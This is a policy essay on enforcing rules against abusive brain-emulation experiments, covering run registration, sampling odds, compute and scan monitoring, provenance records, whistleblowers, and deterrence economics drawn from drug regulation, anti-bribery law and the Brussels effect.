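Registration would require the developer to tell a public body about each run before starting it. Each entry would give the saved state, the edits, what the emulation would undergo and for how long. The main benefit is that inspectors would have a list of runs to choose from. Drug regulators have not always had such a list. For the 2007 report, the inspector general had to estimate the FDA's coverage from a public registry because the agency could not identify the total number of clinical trial sites.

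Suppose the firm in the worked example registers all 400 runs, eight of them abusive, and an inspector examines 40 at random. The chance of missing the first abusive run is 360 in 400. If the inspector misses that one, the chance of missing the second is 359 in 399, and so on down to 353 in 393 for the eighth. Multiplying the eight fractions gives about a 43% chance of missing all eight, so the inspector has about a 57% chance of finding at least one.

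The inspector would have to examine 124 runs, nearly a third, to raise the chance of finding an abusive one to 95%. The FDA inspected 0.7% of foreign sites in 2008. At that rate, the inspector would examine about three runs and have only a 6% chance of finding an abusive one. Emulation inspectors could probably check a much larger share than the FDA did, because opening another file is cheaper than flying to another clinic.

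All of these figures assume that inspectors recognise abuse when they see it, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that. If inspectors recognised only half of the abusive runs they opened, the 57% chance of detection would fall to about 34%. The inspector must also choose the sample after the developer has handed over its records, so that the developer can't tidy up the records of the 40 chosen runs. If the inspector finds even one abusive run, they should examine all 400, since the other seven would otherwise probably go unnoticed.

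Besides choosing runs at random, inspectors could give priority to runs that ended early, copies that the developer deleted immediately, and saved states that it restarted many times. The FDA similarly prefers to inspect large or inconsistent sites. Keeping part of the sample random would still be sensible, because developers would soon learn which signs attracted attention.

If the firm leaves the eight abusive runs off the register, the inspector can examine all 392 others without finding any abuse. A developer that planned to abuse an emulation would presumably do this. Sampling is therefore good at catching carelessness and keeping honest developers careful, but inspectors need another way to discover unregistered runs.

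### Looking for the computers

One way to check experiments that run as software is to look for the machines they run on. The hardware an emulation needs depends heavily on the size of the brain. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons estimates how many graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that also run most AI) are needed for models with the simplest kind of neuron. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web edition of a survey of emulation science from a project he led, gives the memory needs. The last column of the table is an inference.

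| Brain | Neurons | GPUs | Working memory | What an outsider might notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 1 | Fits on one GPU | Nothing |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 20 | 1–2 terabytes | Perhaps a modest cloud bill |
| Human | 86 billion | About 20,000 | 1–3 petabytes | A large data centre |

These estimates imply roughly 4 million neurons per GPU. If a GPU could handle only 1 million, a mouse would need 70 GPUs and a human 86,000, while the fly would still need one. More realistic neuron models would raise all the figures. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that the 2008 roadmap's estimates for a human brain ranged from 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>30</sup> calculations per second because nobody knew how much biological detail an emulation needs, which is still unknown.

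At present, a regulator that watched for very large computer clusters might detect a human emulation, but it could not detect a fly emulation running on a gaming computer. A mouse emulation would be nearly as easy to hide. If each GPU, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, a mouse emulation would need 28 kilowatts, less than many fast chargers for electric cars, and a human emulation would need 28 megawatts. Chomanski suggests that monitoring energy use might reveal hidden laboratories, but this would help only with the largest ones.

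Even for human emulations, a power meter can't show what the computers are doing. Zanichelli and colleagues mention that xAI, an AI company, had built a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. A 20,000-GPU emulation there could look like ordinary AI work. Cloud companies might know more about their customers' programs, and a law could make them report very large orders. Running a human emulation for one hour 400 times would use 8 million GPU-hours, which no cloud company would overlook. But a firm with its own cluster would have no cloud company to report it.

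A developer could also trade speed for size. The largest human-scale simulation so far ran on about 14,000 GPUs and took 120 seconds to compute each second of brain activity, so simulating five minutes took about ten hours. An engineer who wanted to see 30 seconds of an emulation's reactions to a new edit might be willing to wait an hour. Zanichelli and colleagues describe another way to reduce computation, event-driven simulation, in which the computer updates a neuron or synapse only when a signal arrives. They estimate that this could reduce the calculations by a couple of orders of magnitude, though large, busy networks would gain less.

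Hardware improvements will also weaken compute monitoring. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak processing speed has tripled every two years, while the speed of reading from memory has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. Schons thinks the first human emulation might arrive in the late 2040s, but that it could take 20 to 50 years longer. If these hardware trends continued for 20 years, a job that needs 20,000 GPUs today would need only one if processing speed were the limit, about 180 if memory speed were the limit, or about 700 if the links were. The trends may not last that long, and a more detailed emulation would need more GPUs. Still, a threshold based on today's clusters could be useless by the time there is a human emulation to protect.

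Compute records would help most when the hidden work is large compared with the declared work. If a firm declared 400 runs and hid eight more of the same size, its compute use would rise by only 2%, which it could blame on crashed programs and idle machines. Hiding another 400 runs would double its compute use.

### Provenance records and hardware that vouches for itself

A provenance record should make it difficult to alter the account of a run afterwards. The usual method uses a hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing even one character of the file produces a completely different hash. The developer could calculate a hash of the saved state before a run, and of the log after it, and send both hashes to an outside body. Each entry in the record would include the hash of the previous entry. If the developer later replaced a log showing distress with one showing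 calm, the new hash would not match the one the outside body held.

This technology is old and reliable, but it shows only that the record hasn't changed since the developer submitted it, so a log that was false from the start would still pass the check. The outside body also needs to hold more than hashes, because a developer can claim that it lost the files. The body could keep encrypted copies of the logs and open them only when an inspector had grounds to ask.

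Attested hardware would help against false entries. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside the processor, which uses it to sign a statement about which software it is running. An inspector can check the signature without trusting the machine's owner. Companies already sell processors and data-centre GPUs that can do this, mostly so that customers can rent servers without the server company reading their data. If an emulation ran only on such hardware, with software that wrote every run to the provenance record, the developer would have to defeat the chip's protection to hide a run on that machine.

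In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack, TEE.fail, that defeats such protection. They put a cheap device between a server's memory and its processor and extracted the secret keys that several manufacturers' systems rely on. With such a key, an attacker can forge the signed statement. The attack requires physical access to the machine and control of its operating system. These requirements would stop most criminals, but an emulation developer that owns its servers has both. Tamper-proof seals, cameras and surprise visits could make the attack riskier, and better chips might prevent it.

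The most closely related research is on checking agreements between countries to limit AI development. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) identify six largely independent ways to check compliance in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Some use security features in AI chips, others use separate monitoring devices that inspectors would attach to the chips, and the rest rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Their main argument is that a country would have to defeat several kinds of check at once to cheat. They also warn that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested, and that governments could abuse them.

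Signed statements from chips and tamper-evident logs are already in commercial use. Chips that reliably show a foreign inspector what kind of work they are doing have only been proposed, and no one has built software that can recognise a running emulation among other programs. The AI proposals also concentrate on very large clusters, which makes them a possible model for human emulations but a poor one for mouse emulations.

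A law could require developers to use attested hardware for any emulation whose work they sell, but it couldn't require this of everybody who owns a graphics card. The feature of this hardware that protects a customer's data from the hosting company would also hide an abused emulation from it. A company that might otherwise have noticed something wrong could truthfully claim to know nothing, unless the law gave inspectors access.

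### Scanners and scan data

For mammals, the most conspicuous stage is scanning the brain, which happens before any emulation exists. With present methods, no laboratory could do it unnoticed. Schons cites a 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, which estimated that imaging one mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and produce about 500 petabytes of data. The web edition of the survey estimates that a human scan would produce 1 to 1.4 zettabytes, at least 2,000 times as much.

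The finished emulation is far smaller than the scan. By the survey's estimates, a mouse emulation would need a few hundred thousand times less memory and could fit on an ordinary disk drive. A 1-petabyte human emulation would take about 22 hours to send over a fast link of 100 gigabits per second, or could be carried in luggage on a few dozen large drives. Controls on the scan would therefore have to work the first time, because border checks would be nearly hopeless once someone had turned it into an emulation.

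A state could license laboratories that scan whole mammalian brains, require them to register each scan, and forbid them to release the data to anyone who has not accepted inspection. For human brains, a laboratory would also have to show that the person had consented. Inspectors could start from the register, because every lawful emulation should derive from a scan listed there. A developer selling an emulation that did not would have to explain where it came from.

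New methods may make scanning less conspicuous. Expansion microscopy swells brain tissue with a polymer so that researchers can trace neurons with ordinary light microscopes, which are much more common than electron microscopes. Schons thinks that this and other recent advances could reduce the cost of mapping a whole mouse brain to about $100 million and the time to about five years. A laboratory could also discard images after tracing the neurons in them, so it would never need to store the whole scan. Licensing comes too late for the fruit fly, because anyone can already download its wiring diagram.

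Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals and to resemble no one in particular, so their records would have to list every donor. If a developer mixed one unlicensed scan with 20 licensed ones, the unlicensed scan would be difficult to detect in the result.

### People who could tell

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, or perhaps 5,000 including related fields. In such a small community, colleagues would probably hear that somebody had built a human emulation, but would be much less likely to hear about eight bad runs.

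Employees who blow the whistle can reveal things no inspector would think to look for, including unregistered runs. In medicine, Dinesh Thakur, a former manager at the Indian drug maker Ranbaxy, told the FDA in 2005 that the company had falsified data on its drugs. In 2013 a Ranbaxy subsidiary pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States, and the company agreed to pay $500 million. Thakur received more than $48 million of it under an American law that rewards people who expose fraud against the government.

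Thakur's case took eight years, and his reward depended on the government having bought the drugs. Emulation law would need its own reward for whistleblowers, perhaps a share of any fine, and protection for employees in countries where revealing company secrets is a crime. Letting whistleblowers deposit evidence, such as hashes or copies of logs, with an outside body would also help, since a developer could delete the originals within minutes. Emulation experiments might still produce fewer whistleblowers, because a small team might contain no one who objected, and an automated experiment might need hardly any team.

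An inspector could ask emulations, such as the firm's winning variant, what they remember and compare their accounts with the logs. If several copies independently described an experiment missing from the register, the inspector would have a strong reason to investigate. But the firm chooses which copies survive, and it could edit the winner's memories or restore it to a state saved before anything bad happened. An interview that turns up no complaints would therefore be weak evidence that the emulations were treated well.

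The emulation might not trust the inspector either. After a few tests like the staged escape in Bradley and Saad's story of Emma, an emulation would have good reason to suspect that a sympathetic visitor was another test. Inspectors could build some trust by talking to emulations regularly, starting before any experiment, on computers the developer doesn't control. Moving a conversation to those computers would mean making another copy of the emulation, and the inspector would then be responsible for that copy's future.

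Lawsuits could force a firm to hand over emails, invoices and staff messages, which are harder to falsify consistently than a log. Chomanski would let other people sue on behalf of abused emulations, and a source person or their family might have an ordinary claim if the firm went beyond the consent it had obtained. However, somebody must first know enough to sue, and poor records make a case harder to prove, as Getty found with Stability AI. A court can draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company destroys evidence after a dispute begins, but this doesn't apply to a firm that never kept records.

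### No complete record, no sale

If the authorities have to prove abuse, a developer benefits from every missing log. A legislature could reverse this by making the seller prove that it developed its emulation lawfully. Under that rule, no one could sell an emulation that lacked a complete provenance record, or the work it produced.

Drug regulation already puts the burden on the company, which has to make its trials available for inspection. Applied Clinical Trials reported that FDA officials wrote in a September editorial that "sponsors and clinical investigators must open their doors to the FDA" before a product reaches the American market. American import law also puts the burden on the company by presuming that goods from Xinjiang were made with forced labor unless the importer shows otherwise.

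The law would have to define "complete" carefully, because no one can prove that they never ran a program. A workable test could ask for:

1. an unbroken chain from each registered scan, through every edit and saved state, to the emulation on sale;
2. a log of every run in that chain and of every other variant in the same experiments, with hashes that an outside body received at the time;
3. a record of what happened to each copy, including deleted ones;
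4. an account of the compute that the developer bought or owned during the period, with any unexplained share below a fixed limit.

Under this test, the firm in the worked example could not just delete its records of the 399 rejected variants. It would have to show when it made the winning variant's edits and what else it tried. If it claimed to have found a profitable edit on the first attempt, an inspector would have reason to be sceptical.

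The test also gives buyers something simple to ask for, such as a certificate from an approved inspector. Certificates would need checking too, since a developer that pays its inspector could look for a lenient one. To prevent this, the regulator could assign the inspectors and collect the fees itself.

The main drawback of an absolute rule is that it would hurt honest developers, especially small ones. A university team that lost a disk might never be able to license an emulation that it had treated well. That would be unfair, since even regulators lose files. When the inspector general asked the FDA for the 129 applications containing trial data that it had approved in 2008, the agency could not find eight of them and could not supply detailed data for 21 more. The law could allow a developer to fill small gaps with other evidence, such as invoices and staff testimony, as long as it reported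 the loss promptly. Storing the records with an outside body from the start would prevent most accidental losses.

Emulations that predate the rule would need separate treatment. If the law barred them all, developers might delete them, and if it exempted them all, developers would claim that new emulations were old. Registering each existing emulation by a fixed date, with a hash of its current state, would limit such false claims. The register would have to accept emulations with bad histories, so that their owners had no reason to hide or destroy them.

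A firm could still get past the rule by doing the work twice. It could run the 400 variants in secret, learn which edit worked, and then register a small, gentle experiment with ten variants, including the winning one. Everything in the record would be true, and the inspector would see a sensible plan, ethics approval, ten well-treated copies and a result that looked lucky. The only trace of the secret runs would be extra compute, which the firm could have bought through another company.

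Inspectors could look for developers that succeed more often than their reported number of tests would predict. If one edit in 400 typically succeeds, a firm that tests ten should find a success only about 2.5% of the time, and a firm that did so in three projects in a row would need a very good explanation. For a single product, such a result would only be grounds for suspicion, and the authorities would probably need further evidence, such as an employee's testimony, an invoice or a copy that had left the firm's control.

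## Working out whether losing market access would deter

The threat of losing market access can deter a developer from its worst runs even if it could probably hide them, provided the sales at stake are large enough to make up for the small chance of losing them. Economists have treated crime as this kind of gamble since Gary Becker's 1968 theory, and the same reasoning can be used to work out where a market-access condition would work and where it would fail.

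### The basic calculation

Assume that the firm is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average result and will take any gamble that pays on average. Let R be the revenue it expects from the product worldwide, and s the share of that revenue that comes from countries applying the condition. Let p be the chance that the authorities detect the abuse and exclude the product. Let G be what the firm expects to gain from unrestricted experiments, over and above what lawful ones would bring. Abuse then costs the firm p × s × R on average, so the threat deters it when

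p × s × R > G

Nobody sells human emulations, so these figures are only illustrative. Suppose R is $10 billion and G is $0.5 billion. If participating countries supply 60% of the revenue, exclusion would cost the firm $6 billion, and p must exceed about 8% to deter it. If they supply only 10%, exclusion would cost $1 billion, and p must exceed 50%. If they supply 10% and unrestricted experiments are worth $2 billion, the firm would gain more than it could lose, and would go ahead even if it were certain to be caught.

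The required chance depends on the ratio of G to R, not on the size of either. A firm that spent over $10 billion building a human emulation would need revenue well above that, but the 8% and 50% thresholds would stay the same if unrestricted experiments still added 5% to its revenue.

A start-up that expects to fail without a breakthrough is harder to deter. If it believes that only unrestricted experiments will produce one, nearly all its expected revenue depends on them, and G is almost as large as R. Then threatening only part of that revenue cannot be enough to deter it.

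### What changes the answer

The formula overstates the loss in some respects, because a firm that loses a customer also saves the cost of serving them. An emulation developer would already have paid for the scan and the model, but it would save the cost of running the emulation, which could be large because a human emulation could take a great deal of compute.

Exclusion may also come late. Eight years passed between Dinesh Thakur's first report on Ranbaxy and the guilty plea, and a firm keeps what it earns in the meantime unless the law takes it back. A short ban likewise lets a firm keep part of its earnings. The limited knowledge test suggested earlier would bar a firm only for as long as the head start it gained, which might cost it two years of sales out of ten.

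The table changes one thing at a time, assuming that the firm earns its $10 billion evenly over ten years.

| Case | Loss if excluded | Chance of exclusion needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case: 60% of revenue at stake, gain of $0.5 billion | $6 billion | 8% |
| Only 10% of revenue at stake | $1 billion | 50% |
| Firm loses two years of sales out of ten | $1.2 billion | 42% |
| Gain of $2 billion | $6 billion | 33% |
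| Serving the lost customers would have cost half the revenue | $3 billion | 17% |
| Extra fine of $30 million | $6.03 billion | 8% |
| Extra fine of $1 billion | $7 billion | 7% |

The share of revenue at stake affects the result most, followed by delay and then the size of the gain. The smaller fine makes almost no difference. It is 3% of one year's turnover, the percentage limit that the EU's AI Act sets for providers of general-purpose models. A $1 billion fine would matter more where participating markets are small. With 10% of revenue at stake, it would cut the required chance from 50% to 25%. But a firm with few sales in those countries probably has few assets there either, so the authorities would struggle to collect the fine where it matters most.

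Wrongly excluding honest firms would also weaken the threat. If the authorities excluded 5% of honest firms, perhaps because those firms had lost some logs, only the difference between a violator's risk of exclusion and an honest firm's would deter violations. In the starting case, the required chance of excluding a violator would rise from 8% to 13%. This is another reason to let developers repair small gaps in their records.

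Personal liability works differently, because it changes the calculation for the people who decide. Suppose a chief executive would earn a $5 million bonus if the unrestricted experiments succeeded, and would give up $50 million to avoid prosecution and prison. A 10% chance of conviction would be enough to deter the executive, however little the firm sells in participating countries. This works only if the executive lives in a participating country, is a citizen of one or wants to travel to one. A firm could hand the decision to somebody with no such connection, though it might struggle to find someone competent and willing. Where participating markets are small, personal liability looks like the most useful addition to the scheme.

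### Certainty and severity

In the formula, doubling the chance of exclusion has the same effect as doubling the loss. Research on crime suggests that people do not respond this way. In *Deterrence*, a review of the evidence, Nagin concludes that the certainty of apprehension deters more than the severity of the punishment.

Nagin relies mainly on five studies of imprisonment. Californians who faced a very long sentence for a third serious offence had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people who did not, but the cost of those sentences probably far exceeded the benefit. Longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. Two studies of young people found no convincing drop in offending at the age when adult courts, with their harsher penalties, take over. In a randomised trial on unpaid court fines, the imminent threat of even a short jail term persuaded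 people to pay. Nagin infers that a penalty has to be unpleasant enough to matter, but making an already heavy penalty heavier deters little more.

Certainty is also harder to achieve than it looks when p is given as a single figure. Nagin describes it as a series of probabilities, such as the chance of arrest and then the chance of conviction after arrest. For emulations, the authorities would have to find the abusive runs, prove the case, defend the ban against appeals, and stop buyers from evading it. The inspector in the earlier example, who sampled 40 of 400 registered runs and recognised abuse half the time, had about a 34% chance of finding any. If the authorities then proved 60% of their cases and made 80% of their bans hold, p would be about 16%. That is enough to deter in the starting case but far too little with 10% of revenue at stake.

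If the firm kept the abusive runs off the register, the authorities might learn of them only through an informant. If the chance of an informant coming forward is 5%, p falls to 2.4%, and exclusion would have to cost the firm about $21 billion to deter it. The scheme therefore depends far more on discovering unregistered runs than on the length of the ban.

The evidence on companies is weaker. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 265 studies of legal measures against corporate offending and calculated an average effect for 19 of 40 categories. Most of the averages pointed towards deterrence but were not statistically significant, and a few measures seemed to make offending worse. Punitive sanctions produced few significant effects. New laws had a modest effect on firms, but only in studies that compared firms at one point in time. Older and less rigorous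 studies tended to find stronger deterrence.

These results don't show that companies ignore penalties, since legal threats that were rarely carried out would probably have weak effects. Simpson and colleagues point out that there is no good national data on corporate crime, that offenders usually run a low risk of detection, and that fines are often smaller than the harm. A 2016 meta-analysis involving some of the same researchers had more encouraging results. *In Search of Donald Campbell*, a policy essay on that analysis, finds its conclusions credible within the limits of the data. It describes more frequent inspections as particularly important and adds that a mixture of regulatory measures also reduces corporate crime.

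A regulator of emulations with limited money should pay for inspectors and rewards for informants before it lengthens its bans. However, the evidence for this comes largely from street crime and ordinary corporate offences. A firm with legal and financial advisers might come closer than a teenage offender to the one in Becker's model, who weighs the expected penalty against the gain, so longer bans might deter it more than that evidence suggests.

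A legal case can also damage people's standing among friends and colleagues, and Nagin thinks these informal consequences may be far worse than the official penalty. They could be a useful deterrent in a field as small as brain emulation, where an engineer known for tormenting emulations might find it hard to get another job. They would deter less if the field came to regard such experiments as normal.

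### Whether firms would follow the strict rule everywhere

The formula assumes that a firm either abuses emulations or doesn't, but a firm might develop one product for strict markets and another for the rest. It might also decide that developing two products is too much trouble and follow the strict rule everywhere.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this last response the "Brussels effect" when the strict rule is the EU's. *Brussels Defect Instead of Brussels Effect* (Kullas, Küsters and Spiegelhalter, 2026) summarises the five conditions she thinks it requires. The market must be large, its regulators must be able to enforce their rules, and the rules must be stricter than those elsewhere. The regulated activity must also be hard to move out of the regulators' reach, as it is when the rule depends on where the customer lives. It must also be impractical for the firm to make separate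 versions for separate markets.

A large club of countries could meet the first four conditions for emulations, although enforcement would be difficult. It is doubtful that they could meet the fifth, which requires separate versions to be expensive. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) explains that separate versions are expensive when developers have to split them early and maintain two sets of technology. An emulation developer could pay for the scan and the basic model once, then start two lines of experiments. The second line would cost little more than its staff and compute.

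Suppose the $0.5 billion gain from unrestricted experiments in this illustration is spread across markets in proportion to revenue. If 60% of a firm's revenue comes from participating countries, selling a lawful version there and a version developed through unrestricted experiments elsewhere would gain it $200 million, before the cost of a second development line. The firm would split its development if that line cost less than $200 million. If only 10% of its revenue came from participating countries, the gain would be $450 million, and the firm would probably split.

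A law could discourage forbidden experiments by excluding a whole firm, including its subsidiaries, from the country's market if it ran such experiments for any market. The firm would then risk its lawful sales too. It could still set up an apparently unconnected company for the abusive work, and its government might object that the ban punished conduct unrelated to the goods being imported.

*Cost-Based California Effects*, Frankenreiter's study of privacy law, shows how readily digital firms treat customers differently depending on where they live. When the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018, Google and Facebook announced changes that applied worldwide, which looked like strong evidence for the Brussels effect. The study followed the privacy policies of 693 websites every week for about two years. Many American services changed their policies, but only a small minority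 gave American users the full European protections. Most of those that adapted to the GDPR took active steps to limit at least some of the new rights to Europeans. The study tracked policies rather than practices, and separating customers by location is easier than separating research programmes, but the result is a reason not to generalise from a few famous companies.

Manufacturers seem to adopt EU rules more often. Kullas and colleagues worked with wvib Schwarzwald AG, a German business association, to survey 40 companies. They found that 72.5% agreed at least partly that their products had to meet EU product requirements when sold outside the EU, by law or in practice. For EU rules on production processes, the figure was 57.5%. An emulation rule would be a process rule because it concerns how the developer made the product, so it might spread less. However, only 42.5% of the companies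 saw having to follow process rules abroad as a disadvantage overall, compared with 70% for product rules. Those that saw a benefit in following process rules most often mentioned fairer competition. With 40 companies, these differences are only suggestive.

Some parts of an emulation rule may spread to other countries more easily than others. Before the EU passed the AI Act, Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively concluded that record-keeping and risk management were among the AI requirements most likely to spread, because companies would find it awkward to do them for only one market. By the same reasoning, a firm might keep provenance records for all its emulations even if it obeyed the limits on distress only for some. Foreign authorities could then use those records.

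Governments can also copy rules. According to Kullas and colleagues, the Eurasian Economic Union and its members have adopted more than 5,800 product standards identical to the EU's. But Brazil dropped a plan for a separate digital markets regime like the EU's Digital Markets Act and turned to German, British and Japanese models, according to Tech Policy Press' *The DMA's Brussels Effect Tested and Contested*. Crum's *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (2025) contrasts the hope that the AI Act will set the global standard with a view of it as one approach among several, open to learning from the others. If the EU cannot count on other governments adopting its AI rules, a smaller group of countries should not expect them to adopt its rules for emulations.

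A firm may even prefer to leave. Centre for European Reform's *If the "Brussels effect" fades in tech markets* reports increasing evidence that technology firms are prepared to withhold new services from Europe or offer a poorer version there. If an emulation developer left participating countries, those countries would lose the product, and they would also lose their leverage because s would fall to zero.

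### Actors the condition would not reach

For some developers, s is zero from the start. Other instruments could cover part of this gap, but each of these developers needs a different one.

An intelligence agency that emulated its analysts would have nothing to sell, so losing market access would not deter it. The main instrument is a treaty duty with no national-security exception. Enforcement would be poor, because a government would be investigating itself and would probably turn foreign inspectors away. Participating countries would have more influence over a contractor that ran the experiments for an agency and also sold civilian products, because they could exclude those products. A military that did all the work itself, in a country outside the treaty, would face little except diplomatic pressure.

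**Firms that use emulations in-house.** An investment company might run emulated analysts and sell only its financial services. Its customers may not know that emulations were involved. The treaty duty is much stronger here, because the company's home state would be investigating someone other than itself. Control of scans also helps, because the duty to accept inspection would still apply to an emulation on the company's private servers. Since the company has customers, a law could also threaten its ordinary business, and s would then no longer be zero.

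Developers that sell only in non-participating countries lose nothing when a participating country bans their product. If they depend on foreign engineers, investors or scans, an emulation version of the research protocol's Article 29 could bind the engineers and investors, and the scan laboratory could refuse to supply data. A developer with a local team and a local volunteer could avoid both measures. It would still need equipment to map a brain, and participating countries that make the microscopes could require buyers to register whole-brain scans. That requirement would become less effective as ordinary light microscopes took over the work. The more lasting remedy is to persuade the developer's country to join, perhaps by offering its careful developers access to the larger market.

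A university team might torment emulations, publish its findings online and never sell anything, so losing market access would probably not deter it. Under the limited knowledge test, honest developers could then use the findings. Funding rules are the best way to deter such a team. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* estimates that worldwide funding for basic neuroscience averaged about $0.5 billion a year over the past 20 years, spread over many small academic grants, and that any single funder entering the field could have an outsized effect. A few funders could therefore set conditions for much of the field, such as registering every run and repaying the grant after a serious breach.

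Journals could also refuse the papers, as Henry Beecher proposed for unethical medical research. Refusal would deny the team much of the credit that academic careers depend on, though the team could still post the results online. It would have little effect on a hobbyist who works anonymously and pays for their own hardware. Journals should still pass on any warning that an edit causes severe distress, or other teams may repeat the experiment without knowing what it does.

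### Does restraint help the careless?

Developers often object that if careful firms hold back, careless ones will take their place. The AI company Anthropic makes this argument in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) to explain why it no longer promises to reduce the risk from its models to acceptable levels regardless of what its rivals do. The policy argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

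Evidence from bribery suggests that careless firms can fill the gap. The OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention requires members to punish their companies for bribing foreign officials. Jensen and Malesky's *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements* (2018) used a survey technique that let managers admit to bribery without being individually identified. After enforcement became stricter in 2010, companies from member countries reduced their bribery relative to competitors from elsewhere. But the Duke Center for International Development's *Did the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention Increase Bribery?* reports that companies from non-member countries increased their bribery enough to offset the reduction. *"Leakage" in international regulatory regimes*, by Chapman, Jensen and colleagues (2021), presents a formal model in which the treaty can produce both changes.

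There are good replies to the argument. Companies that want fewer obligations have an interest in believing it, and, as Bradley and Saad pointed out, it is self-fulfilling. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI-governance research group GovAI, reports that its writers' initial reaction to the change was rather negative, but stresses that Anthropic did not lower any existing protection.

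Firms that accept restraints do not always lose business. Crippa examined investments by 3,871 companies between 2006 and 2011. Companies subject to anti-bribery laws were 27% more likely than others to invest in moderately corrupt economies, but 52% less likely to invest in extremely corrupt ones. Basarik Kasap, in *Economic Analysis of OECD Anti-bribery Convention*, disputes the common worry that the treaty harms exports to corrupt markets. Kasap also argues that researchers should distinguish countries that enforce the treaty from those that have only ratified it.

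The argument is also weaker for emulations than for catastrophic AI risk. If the danger is a single disaster, the most reckless developer may determine how likely it is, so one company's caution may change little. With emulations, each abusive run adds suffering, so a firm that cancels 400 of them prevents that suffering unless its rivals run more in response. They might, as the bribing companies did, but each rival would need a reason to run extra experiments, and a firm that has found its profitable edit has no need to find it again. One firm's restraint would probably prevent some suffering, though less than the number of cancelled runs suggests.

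Making market access conditional on following the rules changes what a careful firm gains by staying careful. Suppose two firms share a $20 billion market equally when both obey the rules. If one abuses emulations and builds a better product, it takes 70% of the market, or $14 billion in sales, and its rival gets $6 billion. Now suppose countries with 60% of the market are certain to exclude the abusive firm. The careful firm then sells $14.4 billion, with $12 billion from those countries and $2.4 billion from elsewhere, while the abusive firm sells $5.6 billion. If both firms abused emulations, both would be excluded and would share the remaining $8 billion.

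The careful firm's advantage disappears if exclusion is unlikely. At the 16% chance estimated above, the abusive firm would still expect about $12.7 billion and the careful one about $7.3 billion. Abuse would be more profitable until the chance reached about 48%. The condition still gives the careful firm a strong reason to help the authorities raise that chance, because each excluded rival leaves it more customers. It could report suspicious products, pay for testing and lobby for more inspectors. It might also make false accusations, or press for paperwork that only large firms can afford, so the regulator should investigate complaints itself and keep the rules affordable for small developers.

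Conditional promises could work alongside the law. Anthropic's policy commits the company to match its competitors' protections, delaying development if necessary, when it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can make a strong case for safety. It also commits the company to hold back when it is clearly ahead. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. For emulations, a public register of experiments and independent inspections could supply some of that information. Each firm could then promise to stay within a limit on copies as long as its rivals did, and would have a way to check.

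### Signs that a regime is failing

The clearest warning would be a series of filings with no reports of severe distress. Suppose 20 developers each register 400 runs a year, or 8,000 in all. At the 2% rate in the worked example, they should report severe distress in about 160 runs. Even if the true rate were one in a thousand, they should report about eight, and the chance of none would be roughly one in 3,000 if the runs were independent. A year with no such reports would therefore suggest that developers were hiding distress, editing out its signs, or defining it so narrowly that nothing qualified.

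Inspection results need a similar check. In 2024, after decades of experience with Good Clinical Practice, about a fifth of the FDA's inspections of clinical investigators still ended in a call for official action or voluntary correction. If inspectors found nothing wrong at any emulation developer, they would more likely be missing problems than seeing better compliance than in medicine. The regulator could test its inspectors without harming any emulation by asking a cooperative developer to plant invented records of abuse in its files, then counting how many the inspectors found.

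Another sign would be firms moving away. Companies threaten to leave more often than they go, partly because the threat helps them lobby. Elcano Royal Institute's *Brussels power, not Brussels overreach* reports that some firms have signalled that they may scale back or pause EU operations because of the EU's due-diligence law, which can place duties on a whole foreign group even if its European subsidiary is modest. A regulator should watch what developers do: where they register new companies, where their engineers move, which laboratories receive scans, and which products they decline to sell in participating countries. It could also estimate s every year. If s fell from 60% to 30%, the chance of exclusion needed in the starting case would double from 8% to 17%, and inspections that had been adequate might no longer be.

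The third sign would be a growing share of compute that registered runs don't account for. Suppose developers' registered runs use 8 million GPU-hours a year, while invoices and cloud companies' reports show that they bought 10 million. The unexplained share is 20%. If purchases rose to 20 million and registered use stayed the same, the share would be 60%. The extra compute might have gone to ordinary AI work, so the regulator would need to ask each developer for an explanation before accusing anyone. Like any check on compute, this measure would miss mouse emulations and developers who never registered, and it would become less sensitive as software improved. The regulator should start collecting these figures in its first year, while most developers still have little to hide, so that it has a baseline for judging later ones.
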